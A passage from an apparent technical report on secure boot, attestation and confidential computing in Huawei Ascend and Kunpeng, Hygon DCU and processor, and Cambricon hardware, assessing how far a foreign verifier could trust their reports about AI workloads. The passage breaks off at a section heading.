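The conference's reviewers noted that the researchers had tested only relatively small models. The researchers replied that supporting a larger model would mainly take engineering effort and that the relative overhead would shrink further. Their reply is convincing for a larger model on a single chip with more memory, but it doesn't solve the problem of the links.

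### What the prototype takes on trust

The researchers measured only speed and accuracy. They argue informally that the prototype is secure, and report no attempt to break into it. The source code is not public, which the reviewers accepted so that companies could submit work to the conference. Publishing it would help outsiders look for mistakes, but they still couldn't install the system on their own 910A if, as described, the chip accepts only firmware that Huawei has signed.

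The key exchange depends on someone certifying that the NPU's key is genuine. Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud provider has a public-key infrastructure (a system of certificates) to do this. But GuardAIn is supposed to defend against the cloud provider. If the provider controlled the certificates, it could certify a key of its own, pose as the NPU and read everything. A real service would need Huawei to certify the NPU's key instead, and customers would have to get Huawei's root certificate from someone other than the cloud provider.

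The researchers also exclude side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. *TDXRay* (2026), a study of Intel's confidential virtual machines, reports that most deployments of confidential computing exclude side channels that arise inside the processor. GuardAIn doesn't protect against denial of service either, so the host can refuse to run a job.

The host can also see the model's structure, because the host's software needs the layout to create the tasks. The model provider can replace layer names with random characters, but the host still sees the layers and the operator sizes. This could be a serious leak for a company with an unusual model design.

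Only one customer can use the NPU at a time. If two users shared a model, a dishonest model provider could collude with one of them and copy the other's data into the colluding user's output. To prevent this, the NPU would have to track who owns each page of memory, which software on the host does now.

The prototype's resistance to physical attacks is harder to judge. Dhar and colleagues argue that a cloud provider gains nothing from physical access because everything that enters or leaves the NPU is encrypted. This encryption protects against someone who taps the connection to the host, but the model and data sit unencrypted in the NPU's high-bandwidth memory while a job runs, and the researchers don't consider an attacker who opens the package. *SecNPU* (2025), a later design from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two other Chinese institutions, is meant to resist hardware attacks, but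 its developers evaluated it in a simulator rather than on a finished chip.

### Protecting a user and convincing a verifier

GuardAIn's customers want the protection to work. The model provider guards K_M and the data owner guards K_D, because each would be harmed if its key leaked. Huawei has no obvious reason to cheat either of them, since a scandal would hurt its sales.

A foreign verifier faces a different adversary from the one GuardAIn is designed to stop. Suppose a government wants to know whether a Chinese company is using its NPUs to train a model above some agreed size. The company may own the machines, the model and the data, in which case it would hold both K_M and K_D and could authenticate any sequence of operators it likes. Every check in GuardAIn would pass, and the encryption would hide the training run from anyone who inspected the host.

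A verifier may also be unable to trust the NPU's maker. Huawei programs the root key and signs the firmware, so it could forge reports if it wanted to help the company being verified or if Beijing told it to. GuardAIn has no defence against this because it treats the NPU and its manufacturer as trustworthy. Gu and colleagues found Nvidia's system proprietary and hard to inspect too, so a Chinese verifier would have much the same problem with American chips.

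### Could a chip prove what it computed?

Task attestation is still the part of GuardAIn most useful to such a verifier. Ordinary attestation identifies the firmware that a chip loaded, but the same firmware can run a chatbot or train a new model. Task attestation also covers the job the chip is running, as workload verification for an international agreement would require.

Despite its name, it doesn't produce a report. It works more like secure boot: if the codes match, the job runs, and if they don't, the chip aborts. Nor would the codes convince a third party, because everyone who has the key can compute them. The chip would instead have to sign a fingerprint of the job with a key that the owner doesn't have, for example:

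report = Sign(private attestation key, nonce || firmware hash || H(B1 || B2 || B3))

The prototype already has much of what such a report would need, though Dhar and colleagues don't propose one. The task scheduler's firmware records every task submitted since the last job finished, and the AI CPUs check each operator before it runs.

For the matrix example, a verifier would learn that the chip ran a copy, a multiplication and another copy, without seeing the matrices. More usefully, it could distinguish training a neural network from running inference on it, while the weights remained secret. Training consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that works out how to adjust the weights, and an update pass that adjusts them. In GuardAIn the model provider compiles all three into one sequence before training starts. Inference needs only the forward pass, so its fingerprint would be different.

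To interpret the fingerprint, the verifier would need to know what each operator does. An owner could write an operator that looks like part of inference but updates the weights, so the verifier would have to review the operators or accept only known ones. The fingerprint also wouldn't show how much computation the owner ran. The same multiplication operator might handle small or enormous matrices, unless its code fixes their size, and the owner could run the sequence once or a million times. The report would therefore need to include the matrix sizes and a counter for the runs.

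The chip would also have to log every job it ran after starting up. Otherwise, the owner could produce an accurate report for one harmless job and leave out the others. Even a complete log would cover only the chips that the verifier knew about, and Huawei's firmware would write it.

A separate device could reduce the dependence on Huawei. Dhar's *Publications* page lists a 2024 paper, written with Sridhara and others, on a "security controller" that handles attestation and access control for accelerators without a TEE. The researchers also designed it to resist physical attackers, and they measured average overheads of 1.5–5%, with experiments on up to 2,236 NPUs running at once. Two governments could in principle have a manufacturer they both accept build such a controller. It could record the commands and data that go into an Ascend chip, but it couldn't confirm that the chip carried out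 the commands faithfully.

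## What do Kunpeng host processors add?

An Ascend NPU depends on a host processor for most things other than arithmetic. Software on the host loads the NPU's driver, sends the NPU tasks and normally carries its attestation reports out of the machine. A hostile host can withhold those reports or substitute ones from another machine, and it can read any unprotected data that passes through it. Huawei's combined AI platform uses the company's own Kunpeng processors as hosts, and these use security designs from Arm. Huawei documents Kunpeng's security much more fully than Ascend's, including sample code for a verifier and lists of expected firmware hashes.

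### From power-on to the operating system

A Kunpeng server has one hardware root of trust in the BMC and another in the processor. The start-up sequence in Huawei's *Secure Boot* runs as follows:

1. The BMC starts first, from its own read-only memory. It checks its security firmware against a root key in its eFuses, then checks the BIOS, the firmware that will start the host.
2. The processor powers on and runs its own read-only code, called BSBC. This code reads Huawei's root public key from the header of the next program, the BaseBIOS, and compares the key's hash with the one in the processor's eFuses.
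3. If the hashes match, BSBC checks the signatures on a second-level certificate and the BaseBIOS.
4. The BaseBIOS uses the second-level certificate to check the UEFI firmware, which sets up the rest of the hardware.
5. The UEFI firmware can check the program that loads the operating system, along with any "option ROMs", small programs on plug-in cards that the host runs at start-up.

Huawei makes the processor's checks of the BaseBIOS and UEFI mandatory. It leaves the fifth step off by default so customers can install different operating systems. Owners can turn it on and import Microsoft's certificates or their own. With factory settings, secure boot therefore gives no assurance about the operating system that loads the NPU's driver.

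The second-level certificate lets Huawei keep its root key offline and sign routine firmware with a key it can replace more easily. If that second key leaked, the processor would need a way to reject the old certificate, but Huawei doesn't describe one. It also doesn't mention a check to block older firmware that has a valid signature.

Huawei's Common Criteria claim for Ascend also names BSBC and BaseBIOS. Huawei's *Hardware RoT* makes the same claim for Kunpeng, with the same four pieces of code. Either the two chips share their boot code, or the Ascend claim partly describes the host. At least one of the four, iBMC, has a traceable certificate. *Comparing certificates*, a page in the sec-certs catalogue of security certificates, lists a Dutch certificate for iBMC version 3.03.00.21, valid from November 2022 to November 2027.

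### The TPM's separate record

The same server can also perform measured boot with a TPM, and Huawei's *Trusted Boot* describes how the record builds up. The processor's root of trust checks the BIOS signature and also sends a hash of the BIOS to the TPM. The BIOS then does the same for the program that loads the operating system. The TPM combines each new hash with the value that it already holds:

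new value = H(old value || hash of next component)

Software outside the TPM can add to this value but can't set it directly, so an altered loader can't erase its own hash. This partly makes up for the check that Huawei leaves off by default, because a verifier can see that the altered loader ran, even though nothing stopped it.

KunpengSecL, an open-source project that Huawei started, collects these records across a data centre. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* (2022), a client on each server reports to a central service, which certifies the TPM's attestation key and checks the results. It can also extract the reference values automatically. That saves a data-centre operator work, but a foreign verifier would have to run the service itself or accept the operator's verdict. By May 2022 the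 project had finished attestation of whole servers. Attestation of PCIe devices, which include accelerator cards, was in "early design stage".

### Confidential virtual machines on the Kunpeng 920

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines under a hypervisor, which divides the processor and memory among them and can read all their memory. A confidential virtual machine (cVM) has memory that the hypervisor can't read.

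Arm processors have four privilege levels: EL0 for applications, EL1 for the operating system, EL2 for the hypervisor and EL3 for the most privileged firmware. TrustZone, which Arm introduced in 2004, adds a "secure world" with its own versions of the lower levels. In 2021, Arm introduced the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which adds a separate "realm world" for cVMs (*CCX*, 2026). Software in TrustZone's secure world can't read a realm's memory.

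Huawei developed virtCCA to provide similar protection on processors without CCA. *virtCCA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that places cVMs in TrustZone's secure world. A small program called the TrustZone Management Monitor (TMM) runs at that world's hypervisor level, secure EL2. The ordinary hypervisor still controls when a cVM runs and how much memory it gets, but the TMM assigns the memory and isolates the cVMs from each other.

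TrustZone's memory controller can mark only eight regions of memory as secure or non-secure. Xu and colleagues therefore reserve one fixed block at start-up and let the TMM divide it. The TMM has about 4,000 lines of code. They consider that few enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, but they don't report such a proof. Five of the ten researchers worked at Huawei, and a Huawei grant supported those from the Institute of Information Engineering at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

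A verifier would need to know a server's exact processor model to tell whether it can run this version, because the name "Kunpeng 920" isn't enough. The Kunpeng 920 that the researchers used in their tests lacked secure EL2, so they moved the monitor to EL3 and emulated the missing functions in software. According to Huawei's *Introduction* to the TEE Kit, which is the commercial version, the kit is for "a new Kunpeng 920 processor model".

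### Two tokens and two keys

A virtCCA report has two parts. The platform token describes the machine's firmware, and the cVM token describes one virtual machine:

platform token = Sign(IAK, firmware measurements || H(CAK public key))

cVM token = Sign(CAK, challenge || cVM measurements)

The processor's root of trust receives an initial attestation key (IAK) and a certificate during manufacture. At each start-up, the firmware generates a new cVM attestation key (CAK) for the TMM. The platform token contains a hash of the CAK, which links the two keys, so a verifier that trusts the IAK can also trust the CAK. The challenge serves as the nonce.

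Xu and colleagues argue that attackers who compromised the TMM still couldn't forge a passing report, because the TMM can't read the IAK. This is true if an attacker replaces the TMM before start-up, since the platform token would then contain the wrong hash. But an attacker who takes over the TMM after start-up could make it sign false cVM measurements with the CAK, and the platform token sent with them would still be genuine.

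In Huawei's *Remote Attestation*, the user checks the cVM token by calculating the expected measurement from the files they supplied to create the machine. To check the platform token, the verifier sends a hash of the IAK's public key to a "remote attestation server", which returns the certificate chain and reference values. The verifier must get Huawei's root certificate separately. If both tokens pass, the user can release the key to the cVM's encrypted disk.

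The reference values also come in a file with each BIOS release. Huawei's *Using a Remote Attestation Demo* shows an example file, dated January 2025, with hashes for six pieces of firmware, including the UEFI and the TEE. A verifier can use these hashes to recognise an official Huawei release, but none of them identifies NPU firmware.

### Native CCA on the Kunpeng 950

In September 2025, Huawei still described native CCA hardware as something Kunpeng would launch. It now has a CCA Kit for "a new Kunpeng 950 processor model", and the kit's *Introduction* lists remote attestation and confidential device passthrough among its features. The cVMs run in Arm's realm world, where the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) takes over the TMM's role. The RMM measures each cVM while creating it and supplies the attestation report, according to the kit's *Remote Attestation* page.

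The cVM requests that report through a standard Linux interface. According to Huawei's *Obtaining the Remote Attestation Report*, software writes a random 64-byte challenge to one file, then reads the report from a second and the device's certificate from a third. These instructions are far more specific than anything Huawei has published about Ascend reports. Outsiders with a Kunpeng 950 server could follow them and test the result.

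### The performance cost of virtCCA

Xu and colleagues compared cVMs with ordinary virtual machines on an early Armv8.4 server with secure EL2, but they don't name its processor. The changes below are calculated from their absolute figures, which are averages of five runs.

| Workload | Ordinary machine | cVM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache web server | 18,703 requests/s | 15,885 requests/s | 15% lower |
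| Memcached data cache | 493,314 operations/s | 425,533 operations/s | 14% lower |
| Redis database | 1,157,936 requests/s | 1,150,684 requests/s | 0.6% lower |
| MongoDB database | 1,930 operations/s | 2,258 operations/s | 17% higher |
| Hackbench scheduling test | 0.564 s | 0.585 s | 4% longer |

Processor and memory tests slowed by 1.8% on average. Programs that constantly use the network slow down more, because each exchange with the hypervisor forces the processor to switch worlds.

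The figures are rough, however. The paper's text puts the Apache loss at 29.7%, about twice the loss its absolute numbers give. For Memcached on the Kunpeng 920, the text reports a 33.8% loss, but the absolute numbers show a 68% gain. Each cVM also had only two virtual processors and 512 MB of memory, and none of the tests used an accelerator. The figures therefore give little idea of how virtCCA would affect an AI server.

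The research design doesn't try to defend against physical attacks such as eavesdropping on the memory bus. Huawei lists memory encryption in the TEE Kit as protection against attackers near the machine, so the product may go further than the prototype. Huawei's one-line description doesn't specify whether the processor detects changes to the encrypted data.

### Extending protection to the accelerator

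Protecting the host is of little use if the cVM sends data to an accelerator that the administrator can read. The usual industry solution, the TDISP protocol, requires support from both the processor and the device. Huawei's alternative, Confidential Device Assignment (CoDA), changes only the processor's side. A circuit in Kunpeng called PCI Protection Control (PCIPC) filters traffic on the PCIe bus, and the processor's SMMU keeps a separate table of device addresses in the secure world. Together, they ensure that only the cVM can reach the device.

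CoDA's first version could separate devices only by the port they connect through. The current version can also give a cVM one virtual slice of a shared device, though a driver on the untrusted host still configures the slices. Huawei reports that storage drives performed as well in a cVM with CoDA as in an ordinary virtual machine, and twice as well as with a common software method. It doesn't publish a comparable result for an NPU.

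CoDA works with existing accelerators because it doesn't require them to authenticate themselves or decrypt anything, but for a remote verifier this is also its main weakness. A device that can't decrypt has to receive its data unencrypted, even though Huawei describes CoDA's aim as encrypting and isolating the path. Someone with physical access could tap the connection or plug in a fake device. A cVM's report could show that Huawei's host firmware is running, but it wouldn't prove that the connected device is a genuine Ascend chip.

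The combined Ascend and Kunpeng platform should do better, since the NPU has a TEE of its own and Huawei extends a security protocol over the bus between the two. Huawei mentions "dual hardware RoTs" and a way to transfer trust between devices, but it doesn't describe the messages that they exchange. The verifier needs to know that the CPU and NPU reports come from the same machine. One way to link them would use the Kunpeng 950's challenge field:

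challenge = H(nonce || NPU report)

The cVM would first get an NPU report containing the verifier's nonce, then request its own report with this challenge. A SHA-512 hash is exactly 64 bytes long, so it would fit. To rule out a relay to an NPU elsewhere, the cVM and NPU would also need an encrypted connection whose keys the NPU's report covers.

### UnifiedBus and large clusters

UnifiedBus is Huawei's interconnect for joining processors and accelerators into a cluster with shared memory. In the September 2025 white paper, Huawei presents link encryption, port access control and device authentication for UnifiedBus as future work.

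A related proposal, Unisec, would divide a cluster into trusted groups. A chip could join a group only after its measurements passed, and the members would share a master key and derive separate keys from it for each session. Huawei claims encrypted speeds from hundreds of gigabits to terabits per second. Encryption at the top of that range would remove the bottleneck that Dhar and colleagues found in the 910A's links. However, if one chip leaked the master key, an attacker might be able to read traffic throughout its group. Huawei's use of several master keys would limit the damage but not prevent it.

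### QingTian on Huawei Cloud

Huawei Cloud customers rely on another root of trust, on a separate card called the QingTian controller. The controller starts from its own read-only memory, checks its firmware and uses DICE to authenticate the host before it decrypts and starts the hypervisor. Huawei launched QingTian in 2017 and says it now uses it throughout its newer cloud servers.

Customers can run sensitive code in a QingTian Enclave, an isolated area with no network connection or permanent storage. According to Huawei Cloud's *Attestation Document*, the hypervisor generates a report containing the enclave's measurements and a certificate chain. Huawei Cloud's *Cryptographic Attestation* describes how the customer can add a nonce and a public key to the report. Huawei's key-management service can then encrypt a secret so that only the enclave can read it.

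The certificates come from Huawei Cloud's own attestation authority. Huawei says that each deployment has a separate authority and that certificates can rotate hourly, which should limit the damage from a stolen signing key. Huawei Cloud also offers a root certificate for public download and publishes the file's hash. QingTian is ahead of Ascend here, because Huawei documents no root certificate for Ascend.

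However, the report covers an enclave under Huawei's hypervisor, not an NPU, and Huawei Cloud both operates the machine and certifies the result. Huawei plans to add accelerators through a system called xEnclave, which would spread measurements and keys across several roots of trust so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system.

### Two roots from one maker

A second root of trust in the Kunpeng host processor helps against outsiders, because an attacker who extracts a key from an NPU can forge the NPU's reports but not the Kunpeng processor's. *CCxTrust* (2024) similarly proposes combining the closed root of trust in a processor's TEE with a more open one in a TPM.

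The benefit is much smaller if the verifier distrusts Huawei. Suppose that an outsider has a 1% chance of defeating either root, independently of the other, and that there is a 1% chance that Huawei itself forges reports. These numbers are only for illustration. With one root, the chance of a false report is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.99%

With two roots, it is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1.01%

Adding more Huawei roots could never bring it below 1%, because Huawei can sign for all of them. The Kunpeng and Ascend roots may also not be independent, since one bug could defeat both if they share their BSBC code.

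Kunpeng servers accept standard TPMs, and one from a maker that the verifier trusts would help somewhat. Huawei couldn't forge that TPM's signature or rewrite the hashes already in it. But the first hashes come from Huawei's start-up code, and if that code supplied a false hash, the TPM would still record and sign it.

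## How do Hygon's processors and accelerators attest?

Hygon has published the format of its accelerators' attestation reports, along with code that checks them, which Huawei has not done for Ascend. *csv-rs 0.1.0*, an open-source library from Hygon, handles reports from Hygon's DCU accelerators and its x86 server processors. An outsider can therefore work out what a DCU report proves without buying a DCU.

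### From 64 bytes to a checked signature

The main steps for an accelerator are in Hygon's *csv_rs/api/dcu/mod.rs*, a file of 230 lines.

1. A program on the server opens the DCU driver and goes through the operating system's list of accelerators.
2. For each DCU, it passes the driver 64 bytes of user data, normally the verifier's nonce. The driver call, in Hygon's *csv_rs/api/dcu/ioctl.rs*, carries these bytes to the DCU and brings back the answer.
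3. Each DCU returns its own signed report.
4. The verifier reads the chip identifier in the report and obtains two certificates for that chip, one for a Hygon Signing Key (HSK) and one for the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK).
5. It compares the user data in the report with the 64 bytes that it sent and rejects any mismatch.
6. It checks that the Hygon Root Key (HRK) signed the HSK certificate, that the HSK signed the CEK certificate, and that the CEK signed the report.

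The library sends the same 64 bytes to every DCU and checks each report separately, without counting the reports or comparing their chip identifiers. An operator with only one DCU could therefore claim to have eight by submitting that DCU's report eight times, and all eight copies would pass. The function that checks a batch of reports also accepts an empty batch. A verifier can close both gaps with a few lines of code that require the expected number of reports and a different chip identifier in each.

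A DCU that the operator leaves out is harder to detect. The server's operating system, which the operator controls, provides the list of accelerators, so the verifier needs another way to learn how many DCUs the server has.

### The fields of a DCU report

Hygon's *csv_rs/api/dcu/types.rs* defines the report as follows.

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | Version of the report format |
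| Chip identifier | 16 | A number unique to the chip |
| User data | 64 | The bytes that the requester sent |
| Measurement | 32 | "Measurement data", with no further definition |
| Reserved | 128 | No defined use |
| Signature usage | 4 | The purpose of the signature |
| Signature algorithm | 4 | The algorithm that produced it |

The signature covers all 252 bytes:

signature = Sign(CEK private key, version || chip identifier || user data || measurement || reserved || usage || algorithm)

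A verifier can learn about the DCU's firmware only from the measurement. The measurement is 32 bytes, the length of one SM3 hash, but Hygon doesn't specify whether it covers the first bootloader, all the firmware or something else. If Hygon combines several pieces of firmware into one hash, instead of listing them separately as Nvidia does, a verifier can see that something changed but not which piece.

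The verifying function never compares the measurement with an expected value, so a DCU with altered firmware could pass. A verifier could add this comparison but would need reference values, which the DCU code doesn't supply. The verifier could record the measurement of a DCU it bought and require the same value from others. That would show the chips run the same firmware, but not that the firmware is sound.

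The report has no defined field for the firmware version, for whether debugging is on, or for whether secure boot is enforced. It also contains nothing about the workload.

### Who issues the certificates

Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/mod.rs* lists six keys, all using SM2 signatures or key exchange with the SM3 hash. The HRK, HSK and CEK form the endorsement chain for a DCU. The other three serve the processor: a Platform Endorsement Key (PEK) for signing its reports, an Owner Certificate Authority key for the machine's operator, and a Diffie-Hellman key for setting up encrypted sessions.

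Hygon includes the HRK certificate in its *csv-rs 0.1.0* library and says the certificate came from its own certificate server. A verifier who downloads the library therefore gets the root certificate without going through the DCU operator. It would still be wise to compare that copy with one from another source.

The certificates for individual chips come from the same server. According to Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/csv/cert/mod.rs*, the library first looks for a local file and, if it finds none, requests the certificates by chip identifier. The download feature is off by default. Its code has no login step or regional restriction, but only a test from abroad would show whether the server answers foreign requests.

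A foreign verifier may not need to contact Hygon's server, because the operator can fetch the certificates in China and send them with the report. A forged certificate would still fail against the root. This also improves privacy, because each request to the server reveals to Hygon which chip somebody is checking. However, the verifier would be relying on old files. The DCU code doesn't check for revoked certificates in either case.

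Hygon doesn't explain where it creates the DCU's private key. Alibaba Cloud says each Hygon processor has a unique built-in key and a certificate signed by Hygon, but doesn't say whether the key is generated on the chip or on factory equipment. In AMD's original design, the secure processor derives the CEK from a secret in the chip's fuses. Hygon may have kept this method, but a verifier would want to know whether the factory keeps a copy of the secret.

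The shared hierarchy creates another risk, because the verifying function accepts any valid CEK certificate under Hygon's root without checking whether it belongs to a DCU or a processor. The two kinds of chip use the same certificate format and, apparently, the same server. Someone who extracted the CEK from one Hygon processor could perhaps use it to sign reports for DCUs that don't exist. Hygon could prevent this by marking the type of chip in the certificate, or by publishing which identifiers belong to DCUs.

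### Confidential virtual machines on the processor

Hygon's processors contain a separate secure processor, which manages keys and signs reports. It supports China Secure Virtualization (CSV), Hygon's technology for confidential virtual machines. CSV has had three generations:

- The first encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key. The hypervisor sees only encrypted data there, but it can read the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine pauses.
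- CSV2 encrypts the registers too.
- CSV3 adds hardware isolation, which keeps the host from accessing the virtual machine's private memory at all. Encryption alone doesn't stop a host from overwriting or rearranging data that it can't read.

According to Alibaba Cloud, the user launches a virtual machine by supplying its file and expected hash. The secure processor computes the file's hash and refuses to start the machine if the two hashes differ. Once the machine is running, it can request a signed report for a remote party.

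That report is much more informative than the DCU's. In Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0*, version 1 of the report contains the launch hash, the owner's identifier and version number for the virtual machine, the policy under which it runs, 64 bytes of challenge data and a separate 16-byte nonce. Version 2, introduced with version 1.4 of the firmware interface, adds the firmware's build number and five runtime measurement registers. The first register always equals the launch hash, and the other four can record software that loads later. A verifier can use the build number to refuse old firmware, which it can't do with a DCU report.

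Alibaba Cloud says the chip key signs the report, but in Hygon's code the PEK signs it. A verifier must therefore check one more link between the CEK and the report.

A cloud customer can tie the processor's report to an encrypted connection. In the system that Alibaba Cloud describes, the virtual machine puts its report, which contains the TLS public key, inside its TLS certificate. A key manager checks the report before it releases the key that decrypts a software image. An operator who relayed a report from another machine would therefore gain little.

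Verifiers can also use Trustee, an open-source verification service. Red Hat's *Introducing confidential containers trustee attestation services solution overview and use cases* lists CSV among the kinds of evidence Trustee accepts, alongside evidence from Intel, AMD and Arm designs. A foreign organisation could run Trustee itself, but the result would still depend on Hygon's root key.

### What Hygon inherited from AMD

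Hygon's processors began as a version of AMD's first-generation Zen design. In 2016 a Chinese investment company, THATIC, licensed AMD's x86 and system-on-chip technology for a joint venture with AMD. According to *AMD处理器ZEN一代之国产化海光*, a set of personal technical notes, AMD had cleared the transfer with the US government in 2015. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Hygon on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. According to the notes, Hygon was left with the 14-nanometre Zen technology it had already received.

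CSV closely resembles AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The notes, which are a weak source, describe Hygon replacing SEV's algorithms, including RSA, SHA and AES, with the Chinese SM2, SM3 and SM4. Hygon's own code supports the connection. AMD's scheme has the same six keys in the same roles, and the same numbers identify the keys' uses. *基于runtime-attestation使用机密容器*, a guide to confidential containers, includes the Linux setting "kvm_amd.sev=1" in its instructions for turning on CSV attestation.

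The DCU library also reads its list of accelerators from "kfd", the interface of AMD's driver for GPU computing, which shows that some of the DCU's software comes from AMD. This is weaker evidence that the silicon does too, because AMD's driver is open source and any company may adapt it.

The resemblance matters because academic researchers broke the early generations of SEV. In one attack, a malicious hypervisor rearranged a virtual machine's encrypted memory so that the machine sent out the decrypted contents. In another, researchers used flaws in the secure processor's firmware to load their own code and extract the CEK, which let them forge attestation reports. Other researchers took control of the secure processor by briefly disturbing its power supply, an attack that firmware updates can't fully prevent.

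Hardware isolation in CSV3 should help against the memory attacks. Replacing AES with SM4 wouldn't help against the others, because they target the code that loads firmware and the circuits that run it, not the encryption algorithm. Whether they would work on Hygon's chips depends on how much of AMD's secure processor Hygon kept and which flaws it fixed. No researcher appears to have published a test of a Hygon processor or DCU against these attacks. A verifier has reason to be cautious, because the most closely related chips failed in the part that signs reports, but there is no evidence that Hygon's version fails too.

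### Features that start switched off

Users must import a certificate before attestation will work on a Hygon processor. In September 2022, a Hygon employee told developers of the Anolis version of Linux that the secure processor must accept this "general security certificate" before users can use Hygon's security functions (fangbaoshun, 2022, *增加Hygon通用安全证书导入API接口,方便使用工具向海光安全处理器导入证书*). These functions include CSV, Hygon's trusted key management (TKM), a TPM function and a trusted platform control module (TPCM), a Chinese design that can also control start-up. Alibaba staff merged the software for importing the certificate in January 2023.

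If Hygon issues the certificates, as their name suggests, this requirement means an operator would need Hygon's cooperation before it could prove anything to a foreign verifier. The post doesn't mention DCUs, and Hygon may have changed the arrangement for newer processors.

The owner then has to configure the machine. The container guide requires a Hygon C86 7291 processor with firmware version 1600 or later, memory encryption turned on in the BIOS, and a newer Linux kernel than the one shipped with Anolis 8.4. Support for CSV3 came later. In December 2024 another Hygon employee, wojiaohanliyang (2024), noted in *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest* that the Anolis 6.6 kernel couldn't yet attest CSV3 virtual machines, and proposed adding the function. A data centre could therefore have processors with CSV3 hardware but software that couldn't request a CSV3 report.

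TKM stores and uses keys in the secure processor, and Hygon has extended it to confidential virtual machines. *Support Hygon TKM (Trusted Key Management) running on CSV virtual machine* (xiongmengbiao, 2024) proposes reserving 2 MB of memory that the virtual machine shares with the host, because the host can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory. The host's kernel translates the address and passes it to the secure processor. Any secrets in the shared memory would need separate encryption, and the proposal doesn't explain whether TKM's messages are encrypted this way.

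The library doesn't list which DCU models it supports. gmt8press' *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026) relays Hygon's claim that its processors and DCUs support confidential and trusted computing, but doesn't name DCU models either. An owner could check whether a given DCU can produce a report by running the library on its server, but a verifier can't assume that it can just because it is a Hygon DCU.

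### Is the DCU connected to the virtual machine?

A customer who runs a model in a CSV virtual machine also needs evidence of a protected connection to a genuine DCU. Hygon's library collects the virtual machine's report and the DCU's report separately and doesn't link them.

The obvious link would be to put the same value in both reports. The virtual machine could create a key pair, hash its public key together with the verifier's nonce, and use the result as the challenge in its own report and as the user data in the DCU's:

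challenge = user data = H(nonce || virtual machine's public key)

This fits easily because both fields have 64 bytes, but it doesn't prove that the two are connected. Neither input is secret, so the host could compute the same hash and request a report from any DCU it can reach. The DCU signs whatever user data it receives, and its report doesn't identify the sender.

The DCU would have to contribute its own key, for example by generating a key pair for the session and including the public key in its report. The virtual machine could then set up an encrypted channel that only that DCU can join. An SM2 public key takes 64 bytes, so it would fit in the report's 128 reserved bytes. Hygon may have another mechanism in the driver or firmware, but the library doesn't contain one.

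The DCU library has no equivalent of the encrypted channel that some Alibaba Cloud servers set up between processor and GPU. Alibaba Cloud rents out these servers, which combine an Intel confidential virtual machine with a GPU. The GPU's driver runs inside the virtual machine and sets up the channel through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating components. After that, only encrypted data crosses the link between processor and GPU.

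### Sharing the root with a third party

One project makes attestation of the processor less dependent on Hygon. CNCF (2025), the foundation behind much open-source cloud software, describes a system that combines CSV reports with TPM reports and is already in production on Hygon servers. The server's physical TPM generates a key, and a certificate authority chosen by the organisation certifies it. Each confidential virtual machine gets a virtual TPM, which has its own key and measures the virtual machine's software. The verifier follows the certificates from the chosen authority through the physical and virtual TPMs to the report.

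A foreign verifier still needs Hygon's root, even if it could in principle agree with a Chinese operator on the authority and the maker of the TPM. The virtual TPM requests its certificate through the hypervisor, which a dishonest operator controls, so the verifier needs Hygon's CSV report to be confident that the virtual TPM runs in protected memory. CNCF also doesn't describe the system as covering DCUs.

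### Hygon against the six conditions

Hygon does better than Huawei's Ascend mainly on the third condition. It also gives outsiders code they can run against a real DCU, so a laboratory with one server could answer several of the open questions below.

| Condition | DCU | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A unique key that nobody can extract | Partly documented. Each chip has its own certificate, but Hygon doesn't describe how it protects the key. | Partly documented. Researchers extracted the equivalent key from AMD's early chips. |
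| 2. Measurement of all important firmware | Claimed, without detail. The report has one undefined measurement. | Partly documented. Reports cover the virtual machine's launch and, in version 2, the firmware's build number. |
| 3. Access to the maker's root certificate | Met. Access to chip certificates from abroad is untested. | Met, with the same caveat. |
| 4. Closed debug access and no rollback | Not documented. The report has no defined field for either. | Partly documented. Version 2 lets a verifier refuse old firmware. |
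| 5. Resistance to an owner with the chip in hand | Not documented. | Doubtful, given the power-supply attacks on AMD's design. |
| 6. Grounds for believing the silicon matches its description | Not met. No independent test appears to exist. | Not met, for the same reason. |

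## What is known about Cambricon and the other makers?

No public Cambricon document appears to describe secure boot, firmware signing or attestation on its MLU accelerators. A few searches in Chinese and English, including for patents, found none, though Cambricon's long financial filings or its driver code could mention one of these functions. The company is too large for a verifier to ignore. Its annual report, *中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026), gives revenue of about 6.5 billion yuan for 2025, up 453% in a year. Cambricon aims to ship 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement*.

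### What Cambricon shows to outsiders

Cambricon gives some of its software only to approved customers. In a November 2022 guide to the MLU220, a small card for edge computers, Cambricon (2022) explained that only business users could download its development kit, and that they had to register, submit their details and wait for approval. The driver came from the same repository, so anyone without an approved account would have had trouble getting the files most likely to reveal a security function. The guide itself is marked "Cambricon Confidential", although it is on the company's public forum.

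The available hardware manuals are mainly for people who install the cards. Cambricon's *MLU270-F Series Intelligent Processing Card User Manual* lists sections on size and weight, cooling, power supply, the NeuWare development software and regulatory compliance. None of these headings concerns security, but installers have little need for a description of the boot chain.

Some Chinese chip companies publish far more. *X5 eFuse 介绍*, from the robot chip maker D-Robotics, explains what eFuses in the company's X5 chip do. The chip has two fuse regions of 128 bytes each. In the secure region, eight 32-bit banks hold the hash of the public key used to check an early bootloader, and four more hold an encryption key chosen by the user. A bank in the non-secure region holds the settings that turn on secure boot and close JTAG, a common debug port.

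Every fuse bit on the D-Robotics X5 starts at 0, and secure boot needs at least one of them set to 1, so it is off until somebody burns the fuses. A customer can sign the bootloader with its own key instead of D-Robotics'. A verifier could learn all this from the documentation before buying a chip. The X5 is not a data-centre accelerator, but its documentation shows that a Chinese maker can publish a fuse layout without revealing any keys.

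### What several makers agreed a chip should have

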